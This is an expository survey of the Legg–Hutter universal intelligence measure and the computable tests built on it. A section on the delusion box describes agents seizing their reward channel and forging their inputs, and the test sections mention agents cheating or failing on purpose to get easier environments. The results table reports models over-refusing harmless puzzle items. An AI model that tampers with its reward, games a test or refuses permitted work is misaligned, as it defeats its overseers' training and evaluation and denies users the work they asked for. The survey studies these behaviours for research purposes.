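On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. An equal loss in the dual environment cancels anything it wins by luck. Without symmetry, the gains and losses don't cancel. If the lever game weighed 1/8 and its dual 1/16, always pulling left would earn 1/16 from the pair. The result also applies to Deep Blue, whose moves depend on the board and not on a reward signal. It gets a tiny positive score for its chess on Legg and Hutter's original measure, but exactly 0 on a symmetric machine, the same as a random agent. A brilliant agent that pursued its own goal and ignored the rewards would also score 0 on a symmetric machine.

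Alexander and Hutter give an informal reason to want this symmetry. Their example is an agent that tosses a coin at the start, then acts as $\pi$ on heads and as $\bar\pi$ on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its dual but makes no meaningful difference, so both versions should get the same score. If any agent with a nonzero score must differ in score from its dual, the coin-tossing agent scores 0, and the scores of $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ add up to 0. They consider this premise natural but don't claim it is a law.

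An agent that always picks the worst action now gets a negative score, although finding the worst action is as hard as finding the best. Similarly, someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test evidently knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore accept the absolute value $|\Upsilon|$ as an equally valid measure. Unlike $\Upsilon$, which measures performance, $|\Upsilon|$ measures an agent's ability to push its total reward consistently in one direction, up or down.

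An owner who knew that an agent's score was negative could reverse its rewards, but on some symmetric machines no program can determine the sign of every agent's score. Alexander and Hutter describe a machine on which one environment and its dual dominate the score. The environment gives a reward of 0.01, then nothing until the agent submits a program. It then gives a reward of −0.51, followed by a reward of 1 if the program ever halts. An agent that submits a program therefore ends with 0.5 if the program halts and −0.5 if it doesn't, so finding the sign of the score for suitably chosen agents would solve the halting problem. Whether any symmetric machine avoids this is an open question.

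Leike and Hutter had asked what properties a good reference machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer. Symmetry removes one bias but leaves the others, because contrived machines have symmetric versions too. Adding the keyword to Hibbard's chess machine would give chess and its dual a weight of a quarter each, and the score would mostly measure whether an agent can play to win or to lose, depending on which is rewarded. Similarly, if a machine gives equal complexity to environments that differ only by a fixed renaming of the actions, an agent's score doesn't depend on the actions' names. An agent can learn a fixed renaming, unlike the scrambling in the indifference prior.

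### Scores beyond the real numbers

If value means the long-run average reward per step, agents that learn from rewards can tie at 0 with all the agents that ignore them. Suppose the lever game gives a reward of 1 or −1 at every step, and the game and its dual each have a weight of 1/2. Agent $n$ pulls left once, uses the first reward to identify the good lever, pulls that lever for $n$ steps, and then pulls left for ever. After $m$ steps, with $m$ larger than $n$, its total reward is $m$ in the game and $2n-m$ in the dual. The mean of these totals is $n$, so the average per step is $n/m$, which shrinks to 0 as $m$ grows.

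Agents 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore all score 0. Yet agent 10 never falls behind agent 9 in either game, and in the dual game it ends up permanently 2 points ahead. An agent that keeps using the good lever forever scores 1. Using totals instead of averages would distinguish the numbered agents, but it would give the same infinite score to this agent and to one that used the good lever on only three steps in four.

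Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, traces problems of this type to the Archimedean property of the real numbers. If one keeps adding the same positive amount, however small, the total eventually passes any given number. In the lever game each agent beats the previous one by the same margin, yet the permanent learner beats them all. Alexander proves that no real-valued measure can represent such a series accurately, where accuracy means that one thing is significantly greater than another exactly when its number is greater by at least some fixed amount. The running times of algorithms have this structure, because $2^n$ eventually outgrows every fixed power of $n$. Alexander thinks machine intelligence plausibly has it too, and presents this as the kind of concrete objection that Legg and Hutter said their sceptics had never offered.

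Number systems with infinitely small quantities can give the agents different scores. One such system is the hyperreal numbers, in which an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers represents each number. An agent's sequence can list its average reward after one step, two steps, three steps and so on. If $\omega$ stands for the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, agent $n$ scores $n/\omega$ and the permanent learner scores $1-1/\omega$, so the scores all differ and are in the right order.

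This approach requires another arbitrary choice. Suppose one agent's total is 0 after every step, while another's alternates between 1 and −1. Each is ahead half of the time. Ranking them requires an ultrafilter, a consistent rule that, for every way of dividing the steps into two sets, treats one set as decisive. Here, it must choose either the odd steps or the even steps. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but the proof gives no way to write one down, and which agent ranks higher depends on the ultrafilter chosen. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* also uses ultrafilters to compare agents.

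Legg and Hutter's own formula avoids the tie in this example because its rewards have a bounded total. With prizes of $2^{-k}$, agent $n$ scores $(1-2^{-n})/2$ and the permanent learner scores 1/2. The scores are in the right order, but agent 10 is already within 0.0005 of the permanent learner. Alexander describes a law of diminishing returns that affects every real-valued measure that keeps such a series in order.

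Real-number scores can preserve any ranking of computable agents, because there are only countably many programs and any countable ranking can be represented in the real numbers. The case for hyperreal scores therefore depends on whether the size of the gap between two scores should be meaningful. In the Legg–Hutter score, that size already depends on the reference machine, which weakens the case.

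Alexander mainly criticizes the reward signal. A robot surgeon might make a series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before, but all far better than killing the patient. Large finite penalties can only approximate this ordering. In one example, a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise nothing. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with a million, the agent will eventually prefer the red button. After press 1,048,576, the blue button takes another 1,048,576 presses to give its next reward, and the same number of presses on the red button would earn more than a million.

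Infinite rewards are a problem in a universal mixture because they outweigh every finite reward, however small the weight of the environment that gives them. For any action, some environment with a positive weight gives an infinite reward for taking it. An agent that maximised expected reward would therefore use finite rewards only to break ties.

### The delusion box

A better scale for rewards doesn't help if the agent can set its own reward. Legg and Hutter put the system that issues rewards outside the agent's control, but their set of environments includes some where the agent can gain that control through the right series of actions.

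Ring and Orseau model this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses. Part of each action is a program that the box runs on the incoming observation and reward. At first this program passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know that the box exists and has to discover it by exploring.

Suppose the agent gives the box a probability of $p$ and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step without it. If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least $p$. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, which assumes perfect rewards in all the worlds without a box. It therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

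$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is two thirds, and for $\bar r=0.9$ it is about 0.91. An agent that is already doing well needs stronger evidence, but as long as $\bar r$ is below 1, enough evidence will take it past the threshold.

This agent is behaving correctly by the standard of the Legg–Hutter score, which would rank a robot that gets a reward of 1 from the box above one that earns an average of 0.8 by cleaning honestly. *Delusion Box*, a wiki article, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier, similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so wouldn't do what its users tried to train it to do.

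### Utility functions over histories

Ring and Orseau's general agent maximises a utility function $u(h)$, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history. AIXI is the special case in which $u(h)$ is the latest reward, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also explains. Ring and Orseau compare four choices of $u$.

| Agent | What has utility | Keeps using the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
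| Reward-seeking | the latest reward | yes |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show a goal achieved | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | a correct prediction of the next observation | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out hypotheses about the world | no |

The goal-seeking agent chooses the box even when $p$ is small, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If achieving the goal takes 10 steps but simulating success takes only 3 steps of false observations, the box is the better option once $p$ exceeds $2^{-7}$ (less than one per cent). The prediction-seeking agent makes the box output something perfectly predictable. Both agents cut themselves off from the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent only has to falsify the reward and can still observe everything else.

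The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because it can't learn about the world from inputs it has written itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best design for a general AI. Their case is informal, which they acknowledge by offering "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. A knowledge-seeking agent also wouldn't do the cleaning unless cleaning happened to be informative.

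A utility function over histories therefore offers no protection if it depends only on inputs the agent can forge. Hibbard's remedy is a model-based utility function, which the agent applies to its learned model of the environment instead of to its raw observations. One could go further and define utility on the whole universe. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the remedy requires an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

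To build such goals into the score, one replaces the total reward with the expected utility:

$$\Upsilon_u(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[u(h)]$$

The forum post *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* calls this change straightforward for any utility function that depends on the agent's sensations and actions. The original measure, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, averages over reward functions as well as environments, so an agent must find out what earns reward to score high. With a fixed $u$, the score instead measures how well an agent pursues one goal, and an excellent agent with a different goal may score close to 0.

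Scoring each agent by its own utility function would make the measure uninformative, because every deterministic policy is perfect for some utility function. One such function gives a point, discounted over time, for each action that matches the policy. Someone has to choose the goal independently of the agent, and perhaps also tell the agent what the goal is, as Goertzel does.

Some utility functions have no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it gives more utility the longer the agent waits, approaching a maximum, but never pressing it gives none. Waiting one more step before pressing is then always better. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function, meaning one for which a long enough beginning of an infinite history fixes the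 utility to within any chosen margin. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition. The utility function in the button example doesn't, because after any number of steps without a press, the utility could still turn out to be zero or close to the maximum.

### When the percepts stop

A percept is the observation and reward from one step. AIXI's mixture includes semimeasures, whose programs may stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can filter these programs out. If a hypothesis gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the only two possible percepts, the missing 0.2 is its semimeasure loss. A score that includes such hypotheses needs a rule for assigning a value to the missing probability.

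Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. Death here means only that the agent gets no more percepts and takes no more actions, since physical destruction requires an agent that is part of the world. The usual value formula counts only the rewards the agent receives. They prove that each policy therefore has the same value as it would if death led to a permanent state with reward 0.

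This makes the zero point of the reward scale important. If staying alive earns an average of 0.6 per step, an agent that knows this will avoid certain death, which is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.4 per step, so the agent will seek death. Such a shift makes no difference when the probabilities add up to 1. Alexander and Hutter compare two slot machines. A player should never quit one that pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that pays between −1 and 0 dollars.

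Survival also changes what AIXI believes. For example, an agent might start with two equally likely hypotheses, one with a 10 per cent risk of death at each step and one with no risk. After it survives 20 steps, the dangerous hypothesis has lost 88 per cent of its weight, and the agent's estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows tends to 0, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still expect to die if it takes certain actions it has never tried.

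Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They instead interpret a program that stops as one that makes no further predictions. The world goes on, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. They evaluate policies under this ignorance with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging for probabilities that don't sum to one. Here it equals the lowest expected utility over all the ways of distributing the missing probability.

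In one example environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $2^{-t}$. If the ending is read as death, with no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=2/3$, while always taking action 1 is worth 1. If it is read as ignorance about what happens next, the result depends on the worst reward that could follow. A third option, Solomonoff's normalisation, scales up the remaining probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1.

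| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The ranking of the two policies depends on the reading. On the ignorance reading, it also depends on whether 0 is on the list of possible rewards, even though this environment never gives that reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that when 0 is the smallest possible reward, the ignorance reading always gives the same value as the death reading, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 for ever.

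With punishments, the death and ignorance readings again give different results, and the ignorance reading breaks Alexander and Hutter's symmetry. Under the ignorance reading, an environment that stops at once gets the value of its worst continuation, which is the maximum punishment. Its dual gets the same value, so the two no longer cancel, and an agent that ignores rewards can score below 0. Under the death reading, both environments get a value of 0 and the symmetry holds.

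The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. If a computer can approximate the utility function from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. Running the programs for longer uncovers more probability, and each new piece replaces a worst case with something at least as good, so the estimate never falls. On the death reading, newly found probability may bring punishments and lower the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter note that this does not directly improve on existing results about computing approximations to AIXI, and they admit that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst.

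The death reading allows a wider range of goals, because a utility function can give each finished history its own value. An agent whose task is to deliver a message might rate a history that ends on delivery above every longer one. The Choquet integral can't express this preference, because it gives an interrupted history the value of its worst continuation.

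## Computable tests built on the measure

Nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score, for several reasons. No algorithm can filter out the programs that stop producing output. An environment's weight depends on $K$, which is uncomputable because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the right output. The score sums over infinitely many environments, and an agent's value in each one depends on an endless series of rewards. An environment may also take years to compute the next reward.

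A test needs a computable substitute for $K$, a finite sample of environments and a limit on time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, admit that these three changes look sufficient, then show that each brings problems of its own. Four tests have made the changes in different ways:

| Test | In place of $K$ | Tasks | Limit on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-test (1998) | Levin's Kt | letter series of rising complexity | running time counts towards Kt |
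| Anytime test (2010) | a version of Kt for environments | environments matched to the agent's level | a time slot for each environment |
| AIQ (2011) | the length of randomly drawn programs | a random sample of programs | 1,000 computing steps per cycle and a fixed number of cycles |
| C-test ONE (2026) | Kt measured on a language model | series of words, letters or numbers | the length of the output counts towards Kt |

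### Kt complexity and the C-test

The computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced Kt complexity in 1973. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\,|p|+\log_2\tau(p) : U(p)=x\,\}$$

Here $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps the reference machine takes to print $x$ from program $p$. Doubling a program's running time adds 1 to its total, the same as lengthening it by one bit. Suppose a 20-bit program prints $x$ after $2^{30}$ steps and a 40-bit program prints it after 16. Their totals are 50 and 44, so the longer, faster program ranks better under Kt. $K$ counts only length, so it is at most 20.

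Kt is computable because it counts running time as well as program length. Suppose a program prints $x$, and its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time is 44. Any program $p$ with a lower total must be shorter than 44 bits and finish in fewer than $2^{44-|p|}$ steps, so a finite search finds the minimum. The logarithm comes from Levin's search method, which runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. The method finishes running $p$ after roughly $2^{|p|}\cdot\tau(p)$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is $|p|+\log_2\tau(p)$. Kt therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, roughly how many steps the method takes to find a program that prints $x$.

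José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to grade the questions by difficulty in the C-test, which they published in 1998. The examinee has to continue series of letters generated by programs for a tiny machine with three registers.

| Kt | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The easiest of these letter series moves forward three letters at a time. The one with a complexity of 12 interleaves a sequence that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) with one that skips every other letter (a, c, e).

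A series qualifies only if no program of similar complexity continues it differently. The test excludes a, b, b, c, c, for example, because the next letter is c if the rule is to write the $n$th letter $n$ times, but d if the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice. This requirement reduces the influence of the reference machine without removing it. If complexity is plain program length and the interpreters between two machines take at most $k$ bits in each direction, a continuation whose shortest program is more than $2k$ bits shorter than that of any alternative remains the simplest after a switch from one machine to the other.

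People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. Other researchers later found that fairly simple, specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test covers at most a part of intelligence. A letter series also doesn't react to the examinee, so continuing it requires no exploration and little planning. Grading takes a lot of computation as well. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports that calculating the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test took more than two trillion program runs.

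### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test for any biological or artificial examinee, of any intelligence or speed. It should give a rough score whenever the examiner stops it and a more accurate one if it runs for longer.

"Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test" measures an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time during the first $n$ steps. Total running time wouldn't work because the interaction has no end. The limit of $n$ steps is needed because response times can grow without bound, as they do in an environment that has to work out at each step $i$ whether $i$ is prime.

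Sampling with the Legg–Hutter weights would repeatedly select the same few simple environments, so the test never uses an environment twice. One of its two other conditions is that an environment must be reward-sensitive, which means that whatever the agent has done so far, it must have two possible continuations of at most $n$ actions each that lead to different total rewards. An agent may still get permanently stuck in part of an environment, provided its actions there still affect its rewards. Draughts fails this condition because some positions lose whatever the player does, but the examiner can fix this by giving a higher score for a loss after 45 moves than for one after 25. The condition also excludes the environments behind Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where one wrong action means a reward of 0 for ever, but it leaves the choice of reference machine open.

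The other condition, balance, requires that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that a random agent's expected reward be 0. Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so even a random agent's total grows with more steps. Averaging over steps wouldn't help, because their total can't exceed 1, so the average would shrink to 0 as the number of steps grows.

In one balanced environment, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty. It presses one of three buttons, one for each cell. The reward is 1 for the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. Four arrangements are equally likely: empty–white–black, empty–black–white, white–empty–black and white–black–empty. Always pressing the first button earns 1/2 per step on average, because the first cell holds the white ball half of the time and never holds the black ball. Always pressing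 the second or third button earns −1/4, and random pressing earns 0. A robot that followed the white ball would earn 1. A random agent's expected reward is 0 in every balanced environment, whereas Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines give it 0 only in the sum over all environments.

Because the test runs in physical time, an agent could cheat by acting at random until its average reward was positive and then stopping. The test therefore counts fewer rewards for an agent that stops early. If the agent takes $n$ actions and the last one comes at time $t$ in a slot of length $\tau$, only the first $\lfloor nt/\tau\rfloor$ rewards count. For example, an agent that takes its tenth and last action halfway through the slot keeps only its first five rewards.

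The whole test is a short loop:

1. Start at complexity level $\xi=1$ with a time slot $\tau$ of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment with a complexity between $\xi-1$ and $\xi$. If there is none, raise $\xi$ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent interact for time $\tau$ and record its average reward $R$.
4. Multiply $\xi$ by $1+R/2$, multiply $\tau$ by 1.5, and go back to step 2.
5. When time runs out, the score is the average of all the recorded values of $R$.

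At level 8, an average reward of 0.5 moves the agent up to level 10, and −0.5 moves it down to level 6. Making the change proportional to the reward discourages agents from failing on purpose to get easier environments. After a perfect reward raises the level by half, returning to the original level takes an average reward of −2/3 or a long run of smaller losses, and these losses all count in the score.

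The growing slots suit agents of any speed, but they favor faster ones. Each slot is 50% longer than the last, so a one-hour test covers 52 environments and a one-day test only 60. Someone who needs a second to react can't act in the first 35 and scores 0 there. Even with perfect rewards in the rest, that person would score about 0.33 after an hour and 0.42 after a day. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow a longer first slot if the examiner knows something about the examinee, but scores from tests with different first slots are hard to compare.

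Adapting the difficulty to the agent causes a deeper problem. An agent that does well keeps moving to more complex environments until its rewards fall to around 0. As more of these results enter the average, its score may sink towards 0 too, whatever level it has reached. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that complex environments contain simple ones, for example when the first action decides which of two simple environments follows, so an intelligent agent should still earn some reward. They leave open whether this holds for their measure of complexity.

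### People and a Q-learning program

In 2011 Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a much smaller interactive test to people and to a Q-learning program. Q-learning, a method from 1989, keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the test's design. The environments had 3, 6 or 9 states, with uniformly random transitions between them, and the rewards and punishments moved through the states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program. The people did no better than the Q-learning program.

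Legg and his co-author Joel Veness suspect that a simple lookup-and-update routine matched people because the environments had a simple but random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. The result may therefore not show that the routine is as intelligent as a person. With nine states and three actions, for example, a program can keep a table of all 27 combinations up to date without forgetting any, while a person has to memorise arbitrary facts and can't use anything they know about the world. The grading also has a weakness, because gzip compression detects repeated text but misses most other regularities. It would find no pattern in the binary digits of π, which a short program can print.

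However, Legg and Hutter had already said in 2007 that humans might score no better than some learning algorithms across arbitrary environments. The tie therefore doesn't necessarily count against the measure, and the scores alone don't show whether it reflects a fact about people or a flaw in the test. The tie does show that tests made of tiny random environments miss whatever separates people from a Q-learning program.

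### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They draw $N$ random programs $p_1,\ldots,p_N$, run the agent once in each, and average its total rewards:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

The formula omits the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ because generating programs from random bits already favors short ones. Every program that computes an environment adds to that environment's probability of being sampled, as in the Solomonoff prior, so the shortest one doesn't have to be found. The disadvantage is that the examiner learns only the length of one of the environment's programs, not the environment's complexity.

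The choice of reference machine determines which kinds of problem the test favours. A machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. Legg and Veness would have preferred a machine resembling the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, but that is much harder to build. They instead chose an extremely simple one, Urban Müller's language BF, which has eight symbols. These move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output, and start and end a loop.

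In each cycle, the agent's recent actions go onto the input tape and the program runs. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and the second becomes the observation. An extra instruction writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. The examiner can't tell a program that never halts from one that is slow, so it discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards' sign is reversed, which gives random agents an AIQ of 0. Trials have a fixed length and no discounting, because discounting would give the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

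Averages of random samples converge slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness used several methods to speed things up:

- Running trials on several processor cores at once made the test up to about ten times faster.
- Stratified sampling divides the programs into groups by their length and the patterns of symbols in them, and takes more samples from the groups where results vary most. This gave a further factor of about four.
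- Common random numbers means testing two agents on the same programs. The variance of the difference between their scores is then $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon_1)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\Upsilon_1,\hat\Upsilon_2)$. If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, this is a tenth of what separate samples would give.
- Antithetic variates means running each program twice, once with normal and once with reversed rewards, so that lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. This usually gave a factor of less than 1.5.

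Stratified sampling also changed which programs the agents were tested on. For one agent, it reduced the share of programs with at most ten symbols from almost 40 per cent to 20 per cent and shifted testing effort to programs with 20 to 40 symbols. Legg and Veness looked at the environments and found those from programs of fewer than five symbols dull and many of those from 30-symbol programs incomprehensible.

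The experiments compared six types of agent. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores its observations and usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, but sometimes tries another. Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, and HLQ(λ) is a version that also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures. With five tape symbols and trials of 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. Every agent except MC-AIXI, which was slow to run, was tested on 10,000 sampled programs. Shorter trials lowered the scores but kept the order, except that MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly.

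MC-AIXI also allowed a finer check because its designers can vary its power. In trials of 50,000 cycles, its AIQ rose consistently as it simulated more futures per decision. A longer memory of past events seemed to help only up to a depth of about eight, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

These results support AIQ in the sense that the agents their designers thought more intelligent scored higher. As Legg and Veness acknowledge, no experiment can show that a test of intelligence is correct. They are encouraged that the first reference machine they tried gave sensible results, and that changing the number of symbols, the size of the observations or the computation limit made little difference. But all of these variants are still BF, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would rank on a Lisp-like machine. Legg and Veness also expected very powerful agents such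 as AIXI to score high on any machine after practising on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's later work casts doubt on this, since practice might not free AIXI from a dogmatic prior.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) replicated the AIQ test with the default settings, then varied the ranges of actions and observations. The results for Freq, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) corresponded well with the original ones, but those for MC-AIXI differed. MC-AIXI is the agent for which a discrepancy matters most, because its first place was the main evidence that getting closer to AIXI raises the score. Vadinský (2018) still considered AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test of artificial systems, despite several known limitations, in the survey *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*.

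### A C-test with a language model as the reference machine

In *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026), Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test and replaced its tiny machine with a large language model, calling the new test C-test ONE. He wanted questions whose difficulty is known in advance, even when no person or machine can yet answer them. Benchmarks graded by human results can't provide such questions, and they lose their value once models solve them.

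A language model can act as a universal machine if it may write as much intermediate text as it likes. Its programs are then prompts in ordinary language, such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". Counting words or characters would ignore the fact that some phrases are much more predictable than others. Hernández-Orallo instead uses the probability that the reference model $M$ gives to each token, or piece of text, after everything before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. The cost $c_M(p\,|\,t)$ of a prompt $p$ that follows a text $t$ is the sum of these bits, and

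$$Kt_M(s\,|\,t)=\min_p\{\,c_M(p\,|\,t)+\log_2\tau_M(p\,|\,t) : M(p\,|\,t)=s\,\}$$

where $\tau_M$ counts all the tokens in the model's run, including its reasoning. The text $t$ is the part of the series that the examinee sees, and $s$ is the part it has to supply. After 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, a model needs no hint to continue with 11 and 13, so the prompt is empty and costs nothing. If the run took 256 tokens, the difficulty would be 8 bits.

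An item goes through four stages before any model sits the test:

1. A mid-sized model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule on a given theme, with a chosen number of facts to recall and operations to apply. One rule is to list the first letters of the chemical symbols in order, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N.
2. The same model carries out the rule several times. The item is valid if the results are consistent.
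3. Gemini then looks for rival rules that fit the visible part but continue differently. "Repeat H, H, L, B, B, C for ever" is a rival until the seventh letter appears. The visible part grows until no rival costs about as little as the best correct rule. The margin is the cost of adding the cheapest exception to a rule.
4. A small reference model has to produce the right continuation from the visible part and a hint. The cheapest hint that works gives the item its difficulty.

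A weak reference model can generate questions for a stronger model this way because it starts with the rule that the stronger model has to find. It only has to apply that rule, with help.

Of 151 items, 107 were valid. With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 had no close rival, and 51 of these passed the final stage. Twelve models took the test. Each had to supply the next five terms and got credit only if all five were right. The scores are averages of three attempts.

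| Model | Items solved, out of the 71 | Difficulty at which accuracy falls to a third |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 (with fallback) | 57.3% | 182 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.3% | 171 bits |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54.0% | 168 bits |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fallback) | 52.1% | 165 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (with fallback) | 47.4% | 161 bits |
| GPT-5 nano | 38.0% | 131 bits |
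| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 37.6% | 123 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.9% | 105 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.0% | 94 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8.9% | 10 bits |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 11 bits |

The difficulties in the last column come from curves fitted to the 51 certified items. Some scores also reflect things other than ability. Fable 5.1 refused to answer 100 of its 213 questions, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified cryptic series as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore let another model answer when one of the three Claude models marked "with fallback" refused. He estimates that this other model supplied about two fifths of the replies in Fable's row. Fable did better than any other examinee on the questions it answered itself, but the Claude models refused mainly harder items, so that result isn't comparable either. GPT-5 nano ran out of its token allowance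 on 73 of its 213 questions, and these counted as failures.

An item's difficulty in bits, its Kt, predicted the models' success well. Its rank correlation with their combined accuracy was −0.79, where −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower accuracy. A model's ability, defined as the difficulty at which it gets half of the items right, correlated at 0.76 with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

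But Levin's time term hardly contributed, since the correlation without it was −0.78. Hernández-Orallo considers the difference within sampling error. A small difference is expected because a hundredfold increase in tokens adds fewer than 7 bits on a scale that reaches 380. Even the number of characters in the rule's original description gave a correlation of −0.68. For the harder half of the items and the six strongest models, Kt had a clearer advantage over this character count, with −0.48 against −0.31.

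The test was meant to measure models more capable than today's. Its hardest item has a difficulty of 380 bits, twice the level at which GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls to a third. But only ten items lie above 190 bits, so the upper half of the scale is thinly covered. An item's Kt is only an upper bound, because the search may have missed a hint that would give a lower value.

The scale still depends on the reference machine. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, only 32 items passed the final stage, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls to a third at an estimated 283 bits, far beyond the hardest certified item, at 190 bits. With Phi-4-reasoning, the corresponding figure is 178 bits. Hernández-Orallo defends using language models as reference machines because they make "simple" mean something close to what people mean by it. However, the items then reflect the English language and Western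 culture, so this version abandons the 2010 test's goal of being fair to apes and extraterrestrials.

SuperARC, a rival test from 2026, takes the opposite approach. Hernández-Orallo writes that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use a fixed set of mostly binary sequences to keep cultural knowledge out, and find that language models usually explain a sequence with the equivalent of "print this sequence". He objects that some of the sequences have more than one reasonable continuation. His own test is also limited to sequences, and he suggests small games as a next step.

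### The score as a continuum

The report *From AGI to ASI* uses the Legg–Hutter score without computing or approximating it. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system with roughly the abilities of the median human in most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. They use the score to place both on one continuum that ends with AIXI. They say that they don't use the score literally, and that with a continuum they don't need to set exact thresholds, as long as ASI lies well above AGI.

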